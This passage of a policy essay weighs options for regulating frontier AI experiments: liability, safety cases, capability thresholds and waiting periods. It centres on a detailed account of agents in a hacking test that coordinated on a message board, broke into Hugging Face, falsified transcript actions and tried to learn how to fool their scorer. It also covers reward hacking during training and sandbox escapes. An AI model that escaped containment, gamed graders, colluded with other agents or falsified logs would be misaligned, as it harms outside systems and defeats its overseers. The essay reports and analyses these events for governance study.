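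Most of the case still holds despite this. Weights on a disk do nothing, and a published method is harmless until someone applies it. Context matters as much as before, since the models could not have broken in anywhere without a route to the internet. However, the case also assumes that testing a model is not a way of using it, and that is now in doubt. Ng classed a model under test as mathematics because it had no end users, but a model with hacking tools and a route to the internet can act on other people's computers even without end users. Frazier and Reddie's comparison likewise depends on the large model staying "confined".

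Ng's position also rests on a low estimate of catastrophe. As an illustration, he put the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and pursues a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 0.1%. He gave less than 1% to the chance that other leading systems fail to stop it, and less than 1% to the chance that it gains the means:

10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million over a century

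Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have already happened. If all the leading systems shared the flaw that made one of them go rogue, the chance that the others fail to stop it would be far higher than 1%. The break-ins provide little evidence about extinction, but they weaken one of his reasons for the 0.1%. He argued that advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law, but a system may know this and still break into a company.

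In September 2026 Ng was still calling the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science", Asianet Newsable reports, though he accepted that cybersecurity threats were real and wanted better testing and safeguards. LeCun's view of AI agents is harder to reconcile with leaving research unregulated. He told the British parliamentarians that agents have "no way of predicting the consequences of their actions before they act". If he is right, an agent with hacking tools is hazardous during testing as well as after release.

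### Liability instead of permission

The defenders' best reply is that a laboratory is already liable if its test damages someone, so tests don't need prior approval. Stoica's principle that conduct illegal for a human must remain illegal when AI carries it out covers a break-in during a test as well as one by a paying user. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports that Meta's chief executive sees liability and customers' distrust of misaligned agents as sufficient incentives, and points to Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model for several months. Under liability law, officials don't have to judge the science, and laboratories that harm nobody have no paperwork to file.

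In the United States, the main criminal law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under it, and compares the case with the Morris worm, another experiment that "escaped the lab". An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction in 1991, although his program had spread without his further direction. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see a possible case under the Act's provision on recklessly causing damage, because OpenAI ran a hacking test with reduced safeguards and a link to the outside world.

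But that provision covers reckless damage only if the access was intentional. Morris launched a program he had built to spread to other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its models contained. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. A June 2026 executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers, but it cannot change what prosecutors have to prove. In Britain, the law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests that the 1990 computer-misuse law may not cover the negligent or reckless release of a harmful system.

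A civil claim for negligence looks more promising, because the victim does not have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who doubts that courts will make AI companies pay regardless of fault. If he is right, victims would have to show that the testing or safeguards were careless, which is difficult while the industry has few settled standards. Another law professor, Anat Lior, thinks courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, such as when a self-driving car runs a red light.

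The threat of legal claims may already affect how laboratories work. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record who approved any test with reduced safeguards, the risk assessment behind it and the containment they relied on. A regulator might ask for much the same records, but here the company keeps them instead of submitting them.

Liability works only if somebody discovers the harm. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed until Anthropic reviewed its own test records. Compensation also depends mainly on the actual loss. According to an account on Schneier's blog, the only customer content the models accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets, so the damages could be small even if the same failure might have caused far more harm. No company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Liability is therefore weakest against rare and extreme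 harms, which are the main reason people propose overseeing research.

Some people who are wary of regulation now accept a little more of it. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) prefers to govern AI applications through existing law, industry by industry, but after the incidents he also supports concrete security requirements for training environments, monitoring for unauthorised activity by agents, and reports of serious incidents involving internal models. Under such rules, researchers could still investigate whatever they liked, but the law would govern how they contain their experiments before anyone outside is harmed.

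## The case for overseeing the experiments

Rules on containment would still let each laboratory decide which experiments to run and when to stop them. Other proposals would put conditions on those decisions too. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (7 October 2026), MacCarthy and Beier call for legal measures to make AI development itself safe. They want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientifically based research protocols, which are agreed procedures for experiments.

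### Why laboratories may not stop themselves

Supporters of overseeing the experiments start from the attacks of summer 2026 on Hugging Face and on government websites in the United States and Australia. They blame how the companies designed and ran the experiments, because the models involved had not been released and safeguards on public access could not have stopped them.

The next premise is that nobody can yet make a model reliably do what its developers intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem, and MacCarthy and Beier regard it as unsolved even for simple programs. A laboratory that cannot rely on a model has to confine it during an experiment. OpenAI tried to confine its models, but according to the article its researchers did not monitor them and gave them all the time and computing power they needed to find a way out.

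Better barriers might have contained those models, and MacCarthy and Beier think OpenAI should have used them. But they expect every barrier to have weaknesses that a capable enough model could find. They conclude that if a laboratory can guarantee neither the model's behaviour nor the barrier's security, it should avoid dangerous experiments until methods of control improve.

Supporters of overseeing the experiments don't expect laboratories to slow down voluntarily, because competition puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. Two competing laboratories would both be safer if both slowed down. But a laboratory that slows down alone may fall behind for good, and one that presses ahead alone may win, so each has a reason to press ahead whatever the other does. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, expressed a similar fear in 2015, the year the company was founded. He wrote to Elon Musk that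 if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A law that slowed every laboratory would allow each to be careful without falling behind the others.

This argument could justify either a modest rule or a drastic one. If OpenAI's barrier was worse than it needed to be, the law can require better barriers and let the experiments go ahead. The July break-in is good evidence for the modest rule. If no barrier will hold a more capable model, the law has to delay or forbid some experiments, but the case for doing so depends on a forecast about models that don't exist yet.

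The prisoner's dilemma doesn't quite fit the facts either, because in a strict one neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have slowed down. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write in the company's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

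Altman and Brockman also say that they make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Some companies may therefore be willing to slow down if they can be sure their rivals will too, and reliable information about rivals could achieve some of what a law would.

Voluntary restraint has been limited so far, however. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic continued its smaller internal experiments during the delay, which will make up some of the lost time. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026). In early November, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) described Anthropic as developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.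 MacCarthy and Beier's conclusion that laboratories need outside rules is therefore better supported than their model of why they need them.

### The safety case for a training run

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that could be the start of such a protocol. In them, it asks developers to write a safety case before a frontier model starts reinforcement learning. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot reach the internet during a run, explain which barriers prevent it, and attach the results of attempts to get past them.

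According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Alignment work is meant to keep a training run from teaching the model bad habits. For example, a model may score well by tampering with the tests that grade its code, and training would then reinforce the cheating. OpenAI suggests that staff and AI agents check the training tasks for ways to cheat, and that graders penalise attempts to use them.

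The graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they punished a model for writing down a plan to cheat, it might learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and people could no longer detect the cheating by reading its reasoning. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and to halt further progress when this recognition reaches set thresholds.

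Containment covers the isolated environments in which the model acts, the research systems that host them, and any service the model could access during training, such as a stored copy of web pages. OpenAI recommends using partly trained frontier models to attack this containment and find the gaps. This is itself a risky experiment, so it requires a safety analysis first.

Monitoring happens while the run is under way. The monitoring system should catch as many misaligned actions as possible, even if this means more false alarms, and should keep records of the agents' activity in storage that nobody can alter. Serious alerts go to a person on call. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically.

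According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, several senior managers must review the safety case before a run can start. They include the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. The managers in charge of the run answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. Developers should be able to trace where a misaligned model's output went, for instance into training data for another model, so they can remove it.

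According to the blogger thezvi's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines also provide for dissent through "pre-mortems", in which people assume that a project has already failed and work out why. The exercise makes it easier for staff to raise doubts about a run that their managers want, and gives the managers something specific to answer before they approve it.

These demands are detailed, but the September guidelines applied only to reinforcement learning, whereas the attack on Hugging Face began in a test of hacking skills. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, goes further by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI now thinks that responsible developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it no longer relies on barriers alone.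 An internal advisory group may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

OpenAI and one of its critics disagree about how strong the argument for a run must be. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, and admits that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Sean Heelan, a critic quoted by thezvi, objects that OpenAI treats training as something that must happen and promises only to minimise incidents. He thinks the company should not train until it can guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. If MacCarthy and Beier are right about barriers, no laboratory could honestly give an absolute guarantee, so Heelan's standard would stop much frontier training, while OpenAI's would permit it whenever the company's own managers found the remaining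 risk acceptable.

thezvi praises the guidelines but would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power does not rest with one level of management. He would count an attempt to break out as an incident even if the barrier held, and doubts that the full list would add up to a safety case for much more intelligent systems. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, sees a deeper problem. In the essay that thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, discusses, Robinson argues that changes to specific rules or laws will not suffice without a change in culture. Managers under pressure to start a run can turn a safety case into a formality, and OpenAI's guidelines give no outsider a veto to prevent it.

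### A public power to block a training run

In September Altman told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train AI systems unless they can make a strong case that the systems will remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Amodei would let a public body judge that case and stop the training run if necessary.

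In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The first was that AI had begun to speed up development of the next generation of AI, and the second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He linked his title to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter by employees of AI companies.

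Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or attacks. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show such behaviour, so researchers could use another year or two. He does not want to halt training.

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law on frontier AI. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. It would also limit how fast AI improves itself and tie progress in capabilities to progress in safety.

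Parekh (2026), in the investor newsletter *AI*, describes how the main parts of this oversight would work. Companies would assess each frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, because an unreleased model can go wrong or be stolen as easily as a released one. They would disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with regulators or independent evaluators. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for risks involving biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. The government could then block a release or an internal training run.

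Parekh calls this "something close to a license to train", since an agency could stop a run even without imminent danger. The agency could stop the run in the earlier example even if the company had rented its chips lawfully, reported its 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and offered nothing to customers. California's SB 1047 would not have gone so far, because its ban on unreasonable risk exempted training.

Amodei also argues that liability is not enough. In passages quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei calls for new rules in addition to existing liability law, with no protection from lawsuits for companies that comply. He would let states set stricter rules than the federal government in most cases. thezvi agrees, but doubts that risk reports and tests will restrain a reluctant company, which could write a report that satisfies the law and reveals little. This objection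 is weaker against an agency with the power to block, provided that the agency has its own tests and the staff to run them.

### Capability thresholds or limits on research compute

In September, Amodei suggested two ways to slow progress. A government could limit the compute that laboratories use for capabilities research, or it could block models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards. According to Parekh, he now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer rather than merely slowing it down. A laboratory that doubled its spending on safety would get no extra compute for research under a compute limit, but under a threshold it could continue as soon as its safeguards were good enough.

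A compute limit, like a compute threshold, would weaken as methods improve, so the regulator would have to keep lowering it. The regulator would also have to separate compute for capability research from compute for safety research, though both may use the same chips and code.

Capability thresholds also have drawbacks. An official can check planned compute before a run begins, but can measure capability only once a model is at least partly trained. By the time a test shows that the model has crossed a threshold, the laboratory already has a model that could escape or be stolen. The regulator would therefore have to test models repeatedly during training and set each threshold well below the level it considers dangerous. The tests can also mislead, since a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

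Parekh points out that a limit on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, whereas capability thresholds would not. This gives chip makers and their investors a commercial reason to favour thresholds, whatever the merits.

### A waiting period between generations

Amodei's most specific proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of it. AI companies have for years used models for routine work such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor would then build another. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should do it.

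Amodei would require a company that trains a model significantly more capable than earlier ones to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The delay would give staff time to study the model before it influenced the next one. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the delay to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

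Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the delay as an experiment. It covers every newly trained model that advances the frontier and exempts safety research, so staff can use the new model to look for flaws but not to design a better model. The exemption is sensible because the delay is meant to help safety work catch up, but somebody has to decide which work counts as safety research. A tool that finds errors in training code, for example, may help with both safety research and designing a better model.

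The effect of a mandatory wait between models depends on how quickly one model follows another. If a new generation takes six months to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8% at most, since older models can continue the research in the meantime. If AI reduced the work to two weeks, the same wait would double the cycle. Even if each model could build its successor instantly, a 14-day wait would limit development to about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait to six, and a 90-day wait to four.

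Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short. He assumes for the sake of argument that Anthropic could lose control after six more generations, and that nothing at all progresses during the waits:

6 × 14 = 84 days

Anthropic would thus delay a catastrophe by less than three months, and he calls both assumptions optimistic. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour is not enough and the driver has to stop. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. He therefore rejects Amodei's reluctance to adopt the longer wait before rivals are required to.

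His arithmetic is a fair criticism of Anthropic's voluntary rule, but the time gained depends heavily on the length of the wait. On the same assumptions, a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei said in September that researchers could use. Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step. A short trial can at least show whether staff follow such a rule and where they disagree about safety research, though it cannot show that two weeks is enough to understand a new model.

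Some politicians agree with Häggström that slowing down is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such AI first, because it offers great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi points out that Amodei does not explain that last belief in his essay. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely disaster is.

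### OpenAI's shared limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November, OpenAI made its own proposal to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if people cannot understand it. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before its models passed each capability threshold.

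To set the thresholds they suggest perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better. A perfect predictor would score 1, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would score 4.

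Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a basis for regulation. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories cannot easily compare scores and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A threshold based on perplexity alone could miss a model that had learned, through reinforcement learning, to carry out long hacking tasks.

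OpenAI's first threshold would depend on monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This is a more useful condition for an experiment than a general score because it concerns whether staff could notice trouble in time to stop a run. But OpenAI has not said how well a monitor would have to perform.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the limits "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. The table shows that enforcement is one of the missing details.

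| Proposal | When it applies | What it could stop | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety case | Before and during reinforcement learning | The run | Senior managers, with automatic pauses for unanswered alerts |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | When capabilities outrun safeguards | Training or deployment | A qualified agency, under a law |
| Anthropic's waiting period | For 14 days after training a frontier model | Use of that model in capability research | Anthropic |
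| Amodei's legal waiting period | For 60 to 90 days, or longer | The same use | A law, with an agency able to extend the wait |
| OpenAI's shared limits | At successive capability thresholds | Progress to more capable models | Not specified |

OpenAI was once clearer about where oversight should apply. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect and audit the largest projects and restrict deployment. It also raised the possibility of limiting annual growth in capabilities. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, however, earlier in 2026 the company wanted the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments".

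Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up an industry standards body by early 2027. It could write shared limits, but it would still need a way to bind a company that refused to join.

### Who controls the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Like Ng, he expects the leading companies to write the rules and shut others out.

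Recent experience supports the worry about officials. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, published in June, that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become a licensing system for frontier models. The government had restricted Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, yet nobody, including the government, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Officials had fired the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within days of his appointment. An agency in that condition could not competently judge a safety case, and its decisions would be open to political pressure.

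Ball nevertheless considers the dangers serious and thinks the government is right to act on them. He also describes officials using power over AI without published criteria, which suggests they will have such power even if Congress passes no law. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, and American constitutional law may require some of the same protection. *Governing AI R&D* concludes that a system of approvals may raise questions of procedural due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes something away. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would make abuse harder, but they would also slow an agency that needed to stop a dangerous run at once.

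Even rules that exempt start-ups would impose their full compliance costs on a firm just as it became a serious competitor to the leading companies. Regulatory capture could also happen less visibly, if an agency relied on the companies' own experts and approved whatever they proposed.

The companies have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay, and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. A law modelled on practices that Anthropic and OpenAI have already adopted would cost them less than it would cost their rivals, and shared standards would protect them from competitors who take fewer precautions. Anthropic and OpenAI also tend to deliver less than they voluntarily promise. For example, OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September, according to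 thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

A proposal deserves more trust when it would restrict the company behind it more than that company already restricts itself. Amodei's proposed law would do this in some respects, because it would make Anthropic wait at least four times as long as it does now, let an agency stop its training runs, and expose it to lawsuits. OpenAI's proposal would not restrict OpenAI at all until someone had set the thresholds and gained the power to enforce them.

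## Where the hazards have arisen: tests, training, internal use and release

Companies and public agencies that set limits on AI research need to know at which stage things have gone wrong. In 2026 the best-documented harm to outsiders came from tests rather than products. The fullest account is of the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, published its own investigation the same day, which its staff had carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

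### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they will need on release. In this one, ExploitGym, an agent (a copy of a model that works on its own with software tools) has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Because OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability, it switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models to hack.

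According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), ExploitGym's developers estimate that nobody can break into 30–40% of the target programs through the intended weakness. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

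According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model of similar scale.

The trouble started during training in May, well before the test, when agents that should have worked alone began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service, and some reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity brought the service down. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which also erased the messages, and evaluations resumed. The managers who handled the outage had not understood that agents were using the service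 to communicate.

On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. METR found that about 1,200 of them used a new message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents whose computing budgets were nearly used up, asking them to run trials that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but might give the group useful information. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

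Citing OpenAI's technical report, Axios says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials and some internal data. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. In the process, agents broke into a system run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and into an account at another service.

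Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. For the next six days they moved through OpenAI's own research network, where they gained administrator access and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI's security staff noticed the activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes how Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

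### What the agents were trying to achieve

Investigators infer an agent's motive from its written reasoning. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained a flag and fail them for cheating. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, and less to steal answers.

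OpenAI puts more weight on stealing answers. It calls agents' attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver", though it also describes agents that kept attacking for days after they had the correct flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn about the scorer. METR's account fits the evidence better, since many agents were confident that their tasks had no answers to steal. The agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer never checked the method.

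The difference matters for prevention because a laboratory can keep a test's answers away from the models that take it, but it is much harder to list every place where an agent might look for clues about how a grader works. Hugging Face was one such place, though it had no part in the test.

Neither investigation found that the agents wanted to do damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Many agents wrote that the attack was unethical or outside their task but joined anyway, partly because other agents had asked for help. A few refused. One agent paused over the same doubts but went ahead when another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline.

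OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. During one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and weak points, and some earned rewards for results they got this way. One copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received a high score. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common over the course of a run. OpenAI says these rewards may have contributed to the attack. If they did, the hazard arose in one experiment and caused harm in another, and reviewing only the hacking test would have been too late to correct the training.

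The agents also interfered with the evidence. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR studied (about 7%) contain actions that an agent falsified. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious trials aimed at fooling the scorer rather than people, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. An inspector who relied on a laboratory's own logs would therefore want copies that the agents could not access.

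Several limits affect how far outsiders can rely on METR's investigation. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information, although METR says its report discloses any other removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators could not run the research model. To get through the transcripts in six days, they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they acknowledge that it might have misled them. They accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, but no other payment. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so what is known about those comes mostly from OpenAI.

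The investigators also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. MacCarthy and Beier quote Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who felt that the incident was more than halfway to an AI takeover. That is her personal judgement, and METR's findings neither confirm nor refute it.

### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Meta and Google also had incidents in tests they ran with Irregular, which assesses the security of AI models. Axios reports that Meta's model hacked real systems before its release.

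In June, agents also gained access to a system belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents probed American government sites during the summer, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). MacCarthy and Beier attribute the Australian and American incidents to research and testing by AI companies.

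The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported unsanctioned behaviour in its own hacking tests. Its findings covered 122 runs. According to Constellation Research, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack something in 19 instances. These tests show that the hazard can arise outside the laboratory that built the model, even when the tester's purpose is safety.

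OpenAI's next escape happened on 20 September, during reinforcement learning. A model got out of an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep offline and reached an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard. Nothing suggests damage on the scale of July's escape, but the model's training tasks need not have had anything to do with hacking.

There may be many more cases. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. We can infer little about harm from these totals, because an incident may be anything from a break-in to a failed request. Hacking tests may also be over-represented among publicly known cases, because models are asked to hack in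 them and because laboratories reviewed their test records after July.

The table shows which rules would have applied to each case. A rule applies if it would have put some duty on the developer or tester, whether or not that duty would have prevented the harm. Entries with "probably" or "perhaps" are conjecture. The entries on compute thresholds assume that each model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is likely for frontier models, though companies rarely publish the figure.

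| Case | Stage of research | Harm to outsiders | Compute threshold | Know-your-customer rule | Release rule | Prior review of the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Hacking test, after warning signs in training | Code run on 41 servers; four private repositories taken | Probably to the model; not to the test | Only to identify OpenAI | Not to the research model; to GPT-5.6 Sol only as a product | Yes, if it covered tests |
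| Australian Medicare, June | Research or testing | Access to a government system | Perhaps to the model; not to the activity | Perhaps, to identify the developer | Probably not | Probably, depending on the activity |
| Anthropic's three organisations, from April | Hacking tests | Three break-ins; malicious package on 15 systems | Probably to the models; not to the tests | Only to identify Anthropic | Not to the tests | Yes, if it covered tests |
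| UK AI Security Institute, 122 runs | Hacking tests by a government body | 19 attempted attacks | Probably to the developers; not to the institute | Perhaps, to identify the institute | Perhaps, if access for testers counts as release | Only if it also bound public testers |
| Meta and Google with Irregular | Tests with an outside company | Real systems hacked in Meta's case | Probably to the models; not to the tests | Perhaps, to identify whoever rented the chips | Probably not to the tests | Yes, if it covered outside testers |
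| OpenAI, 20 September | Reinforcement learning | Contact with an outside chatbot | Probably to the training run; not to its barrier | Only to identify OpenAI | No | Yes |

A know-your-customer rule would have helped least, because everyone already knew that OpenAI and Anthropic were using large numbers of chips. A compute threshold would have helped somewhat more, by identifying the companies whose tests deserved attention. Its defenders claim no more than that for a first filter, and another rule would still have had to govern the tests.

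It is also uncertain whether a prior review would have prevented the July attack. OpenAI had tested its barrier beforehand, but it failed because of weaknesses nobody knew about, so a reviewer who asked only about the barrier might well have approved the experiment. If the reviewer had asked about monitoring, they would have learnt that the software OpenAI used to monitor most of its internal coding agents was not monitoring these ones. A reviewer might also have asked what had gone wrong in earlier runs, though the staff who noticed the message board in May had not made its significance clear even to the managers in charge of the July response.

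### Was it only bad containment?

One narrower explanation of the incidents is that the research was acceptable and OpenAI had simply secured its computers badly. This explanation suits people who want to keep officials away from the science. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the head of the software vendor Coder argues that many sandboxes, the isolated computers on which agents run, lack ordinary controls on network access and privileges, and that a properly configured one would have led to a very different outcome. A software vendor has some interest in that conclusion, but the evidence partly supports it.

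The same article describes a scheme, published in March 2026, for grading sandboxes. It divides the defences into seven layers, such as limits on what the agent can communicate with and which credentials it can see, and scores the strength of each layer from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means nothing enforces the limit, and a score of 2 means the agent cannot bypass it from inside the sandbox, though an operator could change it. An inspector could apply such a scale without asking what a laboratory hoped to discover, and the main attraction of counting chips is that it also avoids that question.

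OpenAI's calculations also support the narrow diagnosis. In tests after the incident, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers' versions have. OpenAI also says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company produced both results after studying the incident, so they may overstate how well the same safeguards would have handled an unexpected one.

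OpenAI's response focused on containment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company paused work in its research clusters wherever frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, and assessed each workload before letting it resume. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

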